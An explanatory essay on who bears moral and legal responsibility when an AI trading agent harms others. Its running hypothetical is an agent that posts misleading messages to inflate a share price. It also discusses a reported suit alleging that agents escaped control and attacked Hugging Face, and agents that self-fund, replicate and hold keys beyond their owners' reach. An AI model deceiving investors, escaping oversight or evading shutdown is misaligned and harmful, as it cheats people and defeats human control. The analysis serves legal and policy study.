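| Culpability | AI makes outcomes harder to predict and control, so people have good excuses | The developer has a good excuse unless it knew of the tendency to deceive. The broker has one for the posts, which it could not see, but a weaker one for the cancelled orders. The builder and Dana have weaker excuses, because one let the agent post and trade and the other did not watch it |
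| Moral accountability | People cannot explain to each other what they did and why | All four. Dana does not know why the agent chose this share, the developer cannot read the reason from the model, and the builder and broker each have only part of the record |
| Public accountability | Citizens cannot get an explanation from public bodies | None of the four, since none is a public body. It could arise if a regulator relied on AI that it could not explain |
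| Active responsibility | People are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it | Potentially all four. Dana may not realise that she owes other investors anything. The builder and developer may regard market harm as the customer's problem. The broker may earn more when agents trade more |

Da Silva objects that calling all these problems responsibility gaps can cause confusion, because they have different causes and solutions. For example, a complete record of the agent's reasoning would let Dana explain what happened, but it would not make her or anyone else guilty of fraud.

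The objection is fair, but some of the problems are connected. Closing the last gap in the table, active responsibility, would help to close the first. Active responsibility concerns what people do before any harm occurs. If customers and builders had clear duties at that stage, anyone who ignored those duties would have a poor excuse afterwards.

### The wish to punish someone

Danaher describes a narrower problem, the retribution gap. When people suffer harm, they look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment. Experiments show that people will punish rule-breakers even when punishing leaves the punisher worse off, and that they base the penalty more on how blameworthy the offender is than on deterrence. As machines do more, they will cause more harm. But a machine probably lacks the mental capacities that would make it deserve punishment, and its makers may not have intended or recklessly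 risked the harm.

Danaher thinks compensation is easier to arrange because the law can make someone pay regardless of fault or set up an insurance fund. But payment may not satisfy people. He notes that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers punished, not just their companies fined.

Danaher's standard for punishment requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. Dana could therefore deserve blame without deserving the punishment the investors wanted. The danger is that the investors, or a prosecutor, would instead target whoever is easiest to reach, such as a human supervisor who had little real control. Danaher also fears that people will lose confidence in the law if it regularly finds nobody to punish.

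One remedy he considers is to make a company's senior managers responsible for its machines, as military commanders are for their troops. Managers would know this in advance, so they would have a reason to be careful. But the rule can be unjust. After the Second World War, the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita was executed for his soldiers' crimes, although his communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of them. The rule would also be hard to apply to an agent built by a loose network of volunteers.

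Danaher concedes that someone who believes in punishing only those who deserve it may see no gap here, since no guilty person has escaped. But what people want still differs from what justice allows. In later work, which Da Silva discusses, Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome, because a machine can relieve people of tragic choices in which every option does harm. That argument doesn't apply to Dana, who could avoid the harm by not trading.

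### An older dispute about resentment

Oimann and Tollon argue that the debate about responsibility gaps repeats one that goes back to Peter Strawson's 1962 paper "Freedom and Resentment". Before Strawson, philosophers commonly assumed that a person's capacities, such as free will, determine whether she is responsible, and that others should then treat her accordingly. On a common reading, Strawson reversed this order, so that being responsible means being someone towards whom people feel resentment, gratitude and similar "reactive attitudes". Defenders of this view usually add that the attitude must be fitting, because otherwise a community could make small children responsible by resenting them.

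Oimann and Tollon sorted seven authors by where they start:

| Starting point | Believe in a responsibility gap | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Capacities such as control and foresight | Sparrow, Roff | Danaher, Kraaijeveld, Himmelreich |
| Practices of holding people responsible | None found | Tigard, Coeckelbergh |

The empty cell supports their claim that an author's theory of responsibility helps determine whether that author finds a gap. The theory can't be the only factor, because the five authors in the top row all start from capacities and still disagree. Seven authors is also a small sample.

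The two approaches raise much the same questions about Dana. On the first, her responsibility depends on what she knew and could control. On the second, it depends on whether the investors' resentment would be fitting, and that depends largely on how much regard she showed for them, which is again a matter of what she knew and what she failed to do. The approaches differ more sharply over the agent itself. Psychologists have found that people readily blame robots, and anyone who bases responsibility on such reactions has to explain why blaming a robot is a mistake.

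*Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024) describes how people make sense of an injury by adjusting feelings such as resentment as they learn about the other person's motives and character. An AI agent can disrupt that process, which harms its victims a second time, whether or not a responsibility gap exists. For example, the investors might learn that software had misled them and still not know whether to be angry with anyone.

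### Answering without blame

Kiener argues that when AI causes harm, too many people are responsible rather than too few. He uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, a duty to explain one's conduct to the people harmed. He proposes that a person has this duty if she caused or contributed to a harm and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if she did nothing wrong.

Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has taken every care runs over a child. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be callous of him to call it bad luck and drive on. He owes the parents an explanation, an assurance that he took care, and perhaps an apology. Many philosophers would deny that he is answerable, because the accident reflects no judgement of his. Kiener replies that the driver's refusal to answer would itself be a form of disrespect.

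On this view, Dana, the builder, the developer and the broker could all be answerable, however small their contributions. Kiener sees a dilemma when so many people are answerable, because it is impractical to question everyone and arbitrary to single out a few.

In financial markets, the problem is smaller than Kiener suggests. Traders constantly cause each other losses, and nobody has a general obligation to prevent that. If 20,000 customers' agents sell the same share on the same news, the customers have contributed to its fall but probably owe no one an explanation. Deception is different, because everyone who trades ought to guard against misleading others. For Dana's agent, that leaves four parties, and each firm can answer for its own staff. Kiener also allows that people who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, so starting with Dana would hardly be arbitrary.

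Answerability may not be enough. Kiener suggests that a fair system of answering might remove the need for blame, unless the answers reveal fault. An honest answer from Dana would reveal fault, and it would not return the investors' $420,000.

#### From answering to repairing

Kiener builds on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner that could also support a duty to repair the harm. A parent who fails to take the children to the beach today still has a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow, making it up to them in another way or at least apologising. When someone loses money, the next best thing to preventing the loss is usually to repay the money.

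The idea applies most clearly if Dana was careless, because she then failed to do something she had reason to do. If she had taken every reasonable precaution, she would be in the lorry driver's position. Under Kiener's argument, she would still have to answer for the loss, but she would not have to pay all of it on that basis alone.

#### Does taking the profit create a duty?

Dana also has $11,000 that she would not have without the deception. Like someone who innocently receives stolen money, she should return it once she learns where it came from. Until then, she can say that she never chose to profit from deceiving people, but she can no longer say so if she knows what the agent did and keeps the money.

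Profit alone cannot be the reason, however. Other shareholders sold the investors at least 340,000 shares at $5.10. If the price would otherwise have stayed at $4.00, these sellers gained about $374,000 from the deception, far more than Dana did. They had no part in it, and few people would say that they must pay the money back. Dana's case differs because the agent was acting for her, on her instruction and with her money.

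A duty based on profit is also limited to that profit, and her $11,000 would cover less than 3% of the investors' losses. If the agent had misjudged its sales and made nothing, she would owe nothing on this basis, although the investors might have lost just as much. Her carelessness is a better reason for asking her to compensate the investors beyond what she gained, and the same is true of any firm that ignored a foreseeable danger.

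## Who must compensate the people who lose money?

The investors who bought at $5.10 have lost $420,000. To recover it in court, they need a legal ground for each claim, either a contract with the defendant or a wrong that the law recognises between strangers, such as negligence. Showing that someone deserves blame is not enough. The agent builder, the model developer, the broker and Dana face different degrees of legal risk, but under current law the investors could well lose against all four.

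### What the contracts settle

A contract binds only the parties to it. A clause like Robinhood's, under which the customer assumes all the risk, may therefore defeat Dana's claim against the broker but not a claim by the investors. The investors cannot use the clause either. Many legal systems let outsiders enforce a contract made for their benefit, but a broker writes this clause to protect itself.

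The terms would matter more if the investors won against the broker, because the broker could then ask Dana to reimburse it. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, expects parties in an AI supply chain to divide liability mainly through contracts. A model developer and a large agent builder can bargain over that division, but Dana could only accept or refuse the broker's terms. If a clause passed her a $420,000 bill and she had no other wealth, the broker could recover at most the $61,000 now in her account.

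### In law, the software is a tool

In law, an agent is a person or company that agrees to act for someone else, called the principal, under the principal's control and with a duty of loyalty. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US law that courts often follow, classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A program cannot agree to act for someone or owe them loyalty, and nobody can sue it for breaking a promise. If it malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the legal consequences for the user are the same as if any other tool had malfunctioned.

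The agent's orders therefore count as Dana's own, even though she never saw them. She owns what the agent buys and must pay for it, just as if she had placed the orders herself.

The same reasoning can cover what software writes. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. When he sued, the airline argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told him. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this a "remarkable submission" because it treated part of the airline's own website as a separate legal entity. The tribunal awarded him about C$650 for negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline owed him a duty of care and carelessly gave him false information.

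Such a tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the case was easier than Dana's. The airline had put the chatbot on its site to answer customers, and this customer relied on its answer when he bought his ticket. Dana's agent posted to the general public, so a court could treat the posts as hers and still find that she owed their readers no duty.

Treating the agent as a tool also protects Dana from vicarious liability, which is liability for another person's wrong. If she had employed a human trader who lied to investors in the course of the job, she could have been liable for the fraud even if she didn't know about it. Software cannot commit a wrong in law, so the investors have to show that Dana herself did something wrong.

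The company behind a program can still be a legal agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mobley v Workday*, in which a US court in 2024 let a claim proceed on the basis that a supplier of AI for screening job applicants had acted as an employer's agent. A broker that runs an in-app trading agent might face a similar argument, though trading for a customer is very different from screening applicants under discrimination law.

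### Whose knowledge counts when two programs trade?

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore court considered what happens when programs make a bargain that no sensible person would have accepted. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange using a program written largely by one of B2C2's directors. He had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, in case the program had data on too few orders from other traders. The normal price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

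In April 2017, an oversight at Quoine stopped its program from placing new orders, leaving almost no orders in the market. The exchange's software then classified two customers as having too little security for their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, roughly 250 times the normal rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms made completed trades final, and B2C2 sued.

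Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, as in England, one side's mistake can undo a contract if it concerns the terms and the other side knew of it. No person on either side was watching the trades, so the majority of the Court of Appeal held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. The court asked whether he had known that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the fallback price and had meant to take advantage of that. It found that he had not. The majority added that, in any case, the customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would never trade for them at such a price, which was not a mistake about the terms. B2C2 won its contract claim.

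Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He thought the law should let the exchange reverse the trades, because a reasonable trader who learned of them would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's test suits a program that always responds to the same data in the same way, because a person chose that response in advance. Nobody chose the methods of Dana's agent or programmed it to post misleading messages, so a court applying the test would have no programmer's knowledge to examine. Mance's question can still be answered in her case, because Dana would have recognised the deception if she had read the posts alongside the trading record. His approach also gives owners less reason to avoid checking what their programs do.

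Neither approach would help the investors much. They knew they were paying $5.10 and were wrong only about what the shares were worth, which is not a mistake about the terms. Even if they could cancel their purchases from Dana, that would undo the sale of at most 10,000 of the 350,000 shares.

### The English Legal Statement

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a Legal Statement on how English law treats unintended harm from AI. Few such cases have reached the courts, and the statement does not bind them, but Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

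Like DeMott, the Taskforce concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does, because the system has no legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights and owe duties. An employer can still be liable for an employee who misuses AI. Some duties are also so strict that delegating the work is no excuse. A hospital, for example, must treat its patients safely and would probably have to pay if an AI system harmed one, even if the hospital had used the system carefully. Financial firms owe their customers various duties, but no one has established that they owe a duty of this kind to strangers in the market.

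Where there is no contract, the main claim is negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell below the required standard, and that this caused foreseeable harm. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that supported the drafters, reports that the Taskforce ranks the parties by how closely they control the use:

- A careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm.
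- The developer of an application with a narrow purpose is also likely to be liable.
- The developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses that it could not foresee or that others did not test enough.

Dana is a user, and a company that sells a trading agent is close to the second description. The model developer's position is weaker than the list suggests, because it could hardly call share trading an unforeseeable use of its model when a large broker advertises a connection to its product. Its better argument is that the agent builder should have tested the model, trading tools and social media together.

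According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it does while acting on its own. Robinhood's terms do not distinguish between degrees of autonomy.

#### Proving who caused the loss

Courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Dana's case passes this test fairly easily if the scheme would have failed had any one of the four parties acted differently. Proving this would be difficult in practice, because the investors would need records that the four parties hold.

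The test fails when several causes overlap. Suppose five people's agents each post misleading messages about the same share, and any three would have been enough to push the price to $5.10. The price would have risen without any one of the agents, so no owner would be liable under the test and the investors would recover nothing. English law has a rule of "material contribution" for such cases. A defendant who broke a duty of care can be liable for contributing substantially to the harm, even if the contribution was neither necessary nor sufficient. Courts have used the rule mainly for industrial disease and medical negligence. Mishcon de Reya reports that the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why it could not apply to AI.

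The rule requires a breach of duty by each contributor, so 20,000 customers would not be liable merely because their agents had honestly sold the same share on the same news.

The investors' own conduct could also reduce their compensation. The Taskforce gives the example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it is dangerous and a safer one exists. A court might similarly reduce the damages of someone who put his savings into an obscure company because of an anonymous post.

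#### What the Taskforce left out

The Legal Statement does not cover deliberate harm, competition law, contracts formed by AI, intellectual property, data protection or public authorities' use of AI. It also excludes the "economic torts", a group of wrongs such as conspiring to damage someone's business. These limits are sensible for a general document, but they leave out many of the legal questions specific to markets. For example, the trading programs that learned to hold back in Dou and colleagues' simulation raise a question of competition law, and *Quoine* was about contracts between programs.

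### Why negligence law seldom covers market losses

The investors' most serious problem is that they suffered what lawyers call pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. They still have their shares, which have only fallen in price. If Dana had carelessly driven into one of the investors, she would have had to compensate him for lost earnings, but she might not have to compensate him if her carelessness made him lose the same sum in the stock market.

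English law generally requires a "special relationship" in which the defendant has voluntarily taken on responsibility towards the claimant, as Bristows' *Can AI be sued?* explains in its account of the Taskforce's draft. In practice, this relationship mostly arises from professional advice or from a statement that a particular person was entitled to rely on, as in *Moffatt*.

Courts have applied this restriction to investors before. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Caparo bought shares in another company, relying on audited accounts that it said were wrong. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that auditors prepare accounts so that a company's existing shareholders can supervise it, and do not owe a duty to everyone who might use the accounts to decide whether to invest. The author of a social media post probably owes its readers no more than an auditor owes the market.

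US courts often reach the same result. In 2019, California's Supreme Court ruled on a gas leak near Los Angeles that had driven thousands of residents from their homes. Local businesses had lost customers, but their premises were undamaged, and the court held that the gas company did not owe them compensation for negligence.

#### The reasons for the restriction

Judges mainly fear that liability would have no limit. In 1931, the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A false rumour can move the price of a share that millions of people own, so one careless sentence could cost its author billions. That fear is less convincing in Dana's case, because both the inflated price and the number of shares bought at it are known.

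Another reason, according to economists, is that one trader's loss is often another's gain. If the price would otherwise have stayed at $4.00, the buyers overpaid by $1.10 a share, or $385,000, and the sellers received exactly that much extra. Only the remaining $35,000 of the buyers' loss reflects the later fall from $4.00 to $3.90. Unlike the value destroyed in a car crash, most of this money has moved to other people. If the law made careless parties pay the full $420,000, they might spend more on precautions than the harm to society justified.

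That is a reason to be cautious about the amount, but it does little to help the person whose savings went to someone else. It also leaves out the harm distrust can do. If investors expect manipulation, they may avoid small companies' shares, making it harder for those companies to raise money.

#### The four possible defendants

| Defendant | The investors' best argument | The main obstacle in negligence |
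|---|---|---|
| Dana | She let the agent trade and post without watching it | She had no relationship with the investors, and she has little money |
| Agent builder | It combined trading and posting tools without testing for deception | It never dealt with the investors |
| Broker | It could see repeated orders and cancellations | Its duties run mainly to customers and regulators, and it could not see the posts |
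| Model developer | It released a model that would deceive people for profit | It is furthest from the trades and may have known nothing of this use |

A person who deliberately deceives investors loses much of this protection and can be liable for their financial losses. Securities statutes give investors further claims. But most of these claims require intent or at least recklessness, and Dana did not know about the lies. Investors therefore have stronger claims when a person planned the scheme than when software found it on its own.

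### What two new laws change

#### The EU's Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not negligent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

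For AI, the directive removes several old defences. Software now counts as a product, including software that customers use over the internet, and AI providers count as manufacturers. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Nor can a manufacturer avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale, if the defect came from software still within its control. It can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may withdraw that defence for some products.

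Victims also get help proving their claims. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence, or the court will presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to the damage, the court must also presume whichever of these the claimant shows is likely. The defendant can try to disprove either presumption. A contract cannot limit what a manufacturer owes the victim.

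Almost none of this helps Dana's investors. The directive covers death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for professional purposes. Its preamble lists pure economic loss among the harms that "should not by themselves trigger liability". Member states may not extend the directive's scheme beyond these limits, but the investors keep any rights they have under other national law.

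The result can look arbitrary. Under the directive, the manufacturer of a defective agent would owe a stranger compensation, even without being at fault, if the agent wiped his family photographs, but not if it tricked him out of his savings. The manufacturer might also owe compensation if the agent corrupted the only copy of someone's private wallet key. The key is data, and the directive covers all material losses that follow from its destruction, which could arguably include the cryptocurrency that the owner can no longer reach.

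The EU also proposed a directive that would have made fault-based claims about AI easier to prove. It might have been more useful to investors, but the EU dropped it. The UK's strict product liability is narrower than the EU's. According to Whittaker, it currently covers AI only inside physical goods, and the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review this.

#### California's AB 316

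Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in a California court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers the model developer, the agent builder and Dana. A broker that supplies only the account and a connection may not be covered, because it does not clearly use the customer's AI. A broker that runs its own in-app agent would find it much harder to argue that it is not covered.

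The bill preserves every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The agent builder in Dana's case could not argue that it was blameless because the agent decided on its own to post. But it could use much of the same evidence to argue that no reasonable company would have expected a trading agent to lie, or that Dana should have supervised the agent. The bill also creates no new duty, so the existing restriction on pure economic loss still applies.

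AB 316 therefore changes the outcome only if a court would otherwise have accepted the AI's autonomy as a defense in itself. *Moffatt* suggests judges were unlikely to do so. The bill is still useful because it prevents defendants from making that argument to a jury.

### Do published incidents make the harm foreseeable?

Blycha and colleagues argue that agents' unpredictability no longer protects those who deploy them. Published cases now show agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions, so a deployer knows or ought to know that this can happen. They cite the House of Lords' decision in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) for the rule that a defendant needs to foresee only the kind of harm. In that case, a boy took a paraffin lamp from unattended road works and was burned in an explosion. The defendant was liable because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, even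 though the explosion was not.

Whether the harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes it. If the court describes it as an agent doing something its user did not authorise, almost everything an agent does wrong is now foreseeable. The evidence is thinner, and comes mostly from experiments, if the court describes it as a retail trading agent deceiving other investors. Byrd's simulated agents learned to post false messages and to spoof, and Blycha and colleagues cite a 2023 BBC report about researchers who found an AI bot capable of insider trading and lying. These examples are closer to Dana's case than incidents in which agents broke into computer systems. Blycha and colleagues also have an interest in the foreseeability argument, since they use it to support their own system for registering and controlling agents.

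A company's own documents may be better evidence against it than news of other companies' accidents. A company that wrote a clause on manipulative trading, like the one in Robinhood's employee contract, would struggle to claim that it had never thought of manipulation by an agent. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, claimants may also use a company's AI policies to show what care the company thought necessary.

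Even clear foreseeability would not secure compensation. Auditors can easily foresee that investors will read company accounts, and they still won in *Caparo*.

#### California's suit against OpenAI

A lawsuit by California may soon test part of this argument. On 16 November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents running on experimental OpenAI models took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

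The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and rejects the idea that AI systems simply ran amok. It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

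OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

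Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and created a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a community shares. He has not sued for negligence. The state wants the court to stop the practices, make the defendants return improperly obtained money and surrender profits, and penalize each defendant $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, but it could count violations differently.

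A similar suit over Dana's agent could bring penalties and an order to change the product, but it might return little to the investors. Most of their money went to other shareholders, so the defendants would have no improper gain of that size to give back. Florida's June 2026 suit over risks to ChatGPT's users is closer to a compensation claim. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the suit alleges negligence and strict liability and seeks damages, but it concerns public safety rather than market losses.

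### Ways to divide the loss

If a legislature decided that investors deserve compensation for this kind of harm, it would have to choose between liability for carelessness and liability without fault, known as strict liability.

Under a negligence rule, a company that took reasonable care pays nothing, and the investors bear the loss. The rule rewards precautions, but investors must prove what a reasonable builder or broker would have done in a field where customs are still forming. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as a rule for developers of foundation models, partly because it is flexible. That defence is mainly concerned with physical injury, and judges have far more experience deciding what care prevents a car crash than what care prevents a misleading post by a trading agent.

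Under strict liability, the investors avoid that argument. The rule also affects how much of an activity people undertake, as the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980. If a company must pay for every harm, even when it has been careful, it has a reason to withdraw a product that does more harm than good. Under negligence, a careful company can keep selling that product.

If one agent in 10,000 behaves like Dana's, as assumed earlier, the claims would cost a broker $42 per account. That is more than 3% of the average balance of about $1,250, and few customers would knowingly pay it. If the true rate were one in a million, the cost would be 42 cents. Nobody knows the true rate, so the risk is hard to insure. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could deter people from using agents at all unless they have a practical way to manage and insure the risk.

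A strict rule must also state clearly when it applies. Every trade can cost someone money, so no legislature would make people pay whenever an agent moves a price. The rule could apply when an agent does something that would be manipulation if a person did it deliberately. The investors would still have to prove that the agent made false posts or placed deceptive orders, but not that Dana or any company had been careless.

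Whichever rule applies, several parties may be liable for the same loss. Under several liability, each pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the investors can collect the full amount from any one party, which must then seek the others' shares from them. Suppose that a court assigned the shares below, that Dana could pay only $61,000, and that the investors collected first from the agent builder.

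| Party | Share of responsibility | Final cost under several liability | Final cost under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 40% ($168,000) | $61,000 | $61,000 |
| Agent builder | 35% ($147,000) | $147,000 | $254,000 |
| Broker | 15% ($63,000) | $63,000 | $63,000 |
| Model developer | 10% ($42,000) | $42,000 | $42,000 |
| Investors | None | $107,000 | $0 |

The $107,000 difference is the part of Dana's share that she cannot pay. Joint and several liability moves this loss from the investors to a company, which can charge its customers more or demand safeguards from its suppliers. The companies object that a rich defendant may pay for a poor one's carelessness. If the investors had collected from the model developer instead, the developer would have ended up paying $149,000 for a 10% share, unless the court spread the shortfall among the companies.

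The Product Liability Directive requires joint and several liability when more than one business is liable. California also applies it to economic losses, but each defendant pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. Under either law, the investors must first establish that each defendant is liable to them.

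## Could the agent itself be made to pay?

The possible defendants discussed so far are all people or companies. If an agent has no owner, or its owner cannot be found, the investors may be able to recover only the money the agent holds. Some lawyers and computer scientists want the law to treat that money as the agent's own and make the agent liable for its debts.

### How an agent can lack an owner

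An agent with a crypto wallet doesn't need a bank, but whoever set it up can usually copy the wallet's private key and so still control the money. A trusted execution environment can prevent this. It is an isolated part of a computer chip that runs a program without letting even the machine's owner read or alter it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) explains that an agent can create its key inside this environment, so that its deployer can't extract the key or sign payments in its place. Spore.fun, launched in 2024, runs LLM agents on this kind of hardware. The agents have their own wallets and social media accounts, issue crypto tokens to cover their running costs, and create successor agents.

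Somebody still owns the machine an agent runs on and can switch it off. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set out what an agent would need to survive this. It would have to earn at least as much as it spends on computing and fees, and start new copies of itself on rented machines faster than anyone shut down the old ones. In April 2026 they found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long. Models have improved since then, and Blycha and colleagues cite an October report by Anthropic that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

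Most people who deploy such agents want to be paid, which gives investigators a money trail to follow. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, the person behind the agent typically keeps owner keys and collects the profit. Qu and colleagues expect early self-funding agents to share a wallet with their developer or give the developer part of their surplus. Anyone who creates an agent that keeps all its earnings has to give up that income.

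Many people can also share control. In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), people who hold a particular crypto token vote on how to run a piece of software and spend its funds. Thousands of strangers may hold the tokens under false names.

Real systems mostly fall short of these descriptions. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, studied ten investment agents chosen from more than 1,900 AI-branded crypto projects. The agents worked in decentralised finance, where people trade and lend through programs on a blockchain instead of through banks and brokers. Only three traded with pooled money, two put money into passive, interest-earning strategies, and five gave advice or simulated trades. Identifiable teams or DAOs ran all ten. Even when an agent's transactions were public, the researchers could not tell whether software or a person had started them. Developers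 on the two leading platforms told them that truly autonomous trading was rare.

An "ownerless" agent may therefore have someone behind it who benefits from the label. But Yu and colleagues picked prominent projects and excluded privately run bots, so they would probably have missed an agent whose owner was hiding. Their survey also ended in late 2025.

### What courts did with Ooki DAO

From 2019, the company bZeroX ran software on the Ethereum blockchain that let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. In August 2021 it transferred control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, and the software went on collecting fees. The CFTC alleged that the founders expected the transfer to put the business beyond the reach of regulators. In September 2022 the CFTC sued the DAO itself for offering illegal trades, acting as an unregistered broker and failing to check customers' identities.

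The statute applies to any "person", a term that includes associations. In its *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the DAO was an unincorporated association, meaning a group of people acting together without forming a company. The CFTC could therefore sue it. The court imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, and ordered the removal of the DAO's website.

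Nobody defended the DAO in court, so the judge had to take the CFTC's factual allegations as true. This makes the decision a weaker guide than one reached after a contested trial. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* explained that anyone who defended the DAO might have been identified as a member and become personally liable. The penalty was owed to the government, not to customers. The action against the founders may matter more. In a separate order, the CFTC (2023) found them liable for the DAO's debts, both as members and as the people who had controlled bZeroX.

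Private plaintiffs took a similar approach in a suit over the same software, described in Goodwin's *Court Holds All DAO Governance Token Holders Can Be Held Responsible* (2023). They argued that the DAO was a general partnership and that every holder of its voting tokens was a partner. Each partner in a general partnership can be liable for all of its debts.

In *Samuels v Lido DAO* (2024), an investor sued after losing money on a DAO's tokens, and the defence argued that the DAO was only software. The court replied that the DAO's alleged actions were "the actions of an entity run by people", and that it had about 70 employees. The court let the claim proceed against three large investment firms that had helped govern the DAO, deciding only that the claim was plausible enough to continue. Goldman, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability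 Purposes*, doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between those firms and a small holder with one vote. According to Duane Morris (2025), the court found in September 2025 that the right to move the dispute to private arbitration had been waived.

All these cases involved people who voted, worked or profited. The decisions are much less useful against an agent that nobody governs or draws money from.

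### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose Dana's agent had no owner. A broker would have asked for a customer's identity documents, so assume the agent traded a little-known crypto token instead. If the figures were the same, its wallet would hold $61,000 and the buyers would have lost $420,000. Seizing the whole wallet would repay 14.5% of the losses, so someone who had lost $1,200 would get back about $174.

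Even that assumes a court can reach the wallet. If the only key is inside a sealed chip, the court cannot order anyone to hand it over, and switching off the machine may leave the money unspendable. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, identify some remaining points of control. Exchanges that turn crypto into ordinary money can refuse a customer. The issuers of some stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a fixed value such as one dollar, can freeze or confiscate them. But an agent could choose a lax exchange or a different token.

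The money may also be gone by the time a court rules. Yu and colleagues report that the treasury of Eliza, the largest agent they studied, fell from a peak of nearly $23 million to about $139,000 at the end of November 2025.

Liability is supposed to discourage harm as well as repair it, and here too the size of the wallet matters. A trader who cares only about money will go ahead with a scheme if

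profit from the scheme > chance of being caught × amount lost if caught

Dana's agent made $11,000. How likely it must be to get caught before the scheme stops paying depends on how much it can lose:

| What the agent can lose | Chance of being caught that makes the scheme unprofitable |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it has hidden the money | No chance is high enough |
| The $61,000 in its wallet | More than 18% |
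| The $61,000 and a further $50,000 deposit | More than 10% |
| The full $420,000 | More than 2.6% |

Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Once the harm exceeds what a party owns, any further harm costs that party nothing. An agent with $61,000 could lose no more than that, even if the buyers had lost $42 million.

### Should an agent be a legal person?

An entity can be a legal person without having a mind. Companies are legal persons, and they can own property and be sued. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) summarises 2019 work by the legal theorist Visa Kurki, who treats legal personality as a bundle of rights, duties and capacities that lawmakers can assemble differently for different purposes. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that some robots might become "electronic persons" liable for the damage they cause, but an EU expert report advised against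 a separate personality for AI in 2019, as *Operational Agency* (2026) notes. More recently, Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility that AI agents could sue and be sued in their own names.

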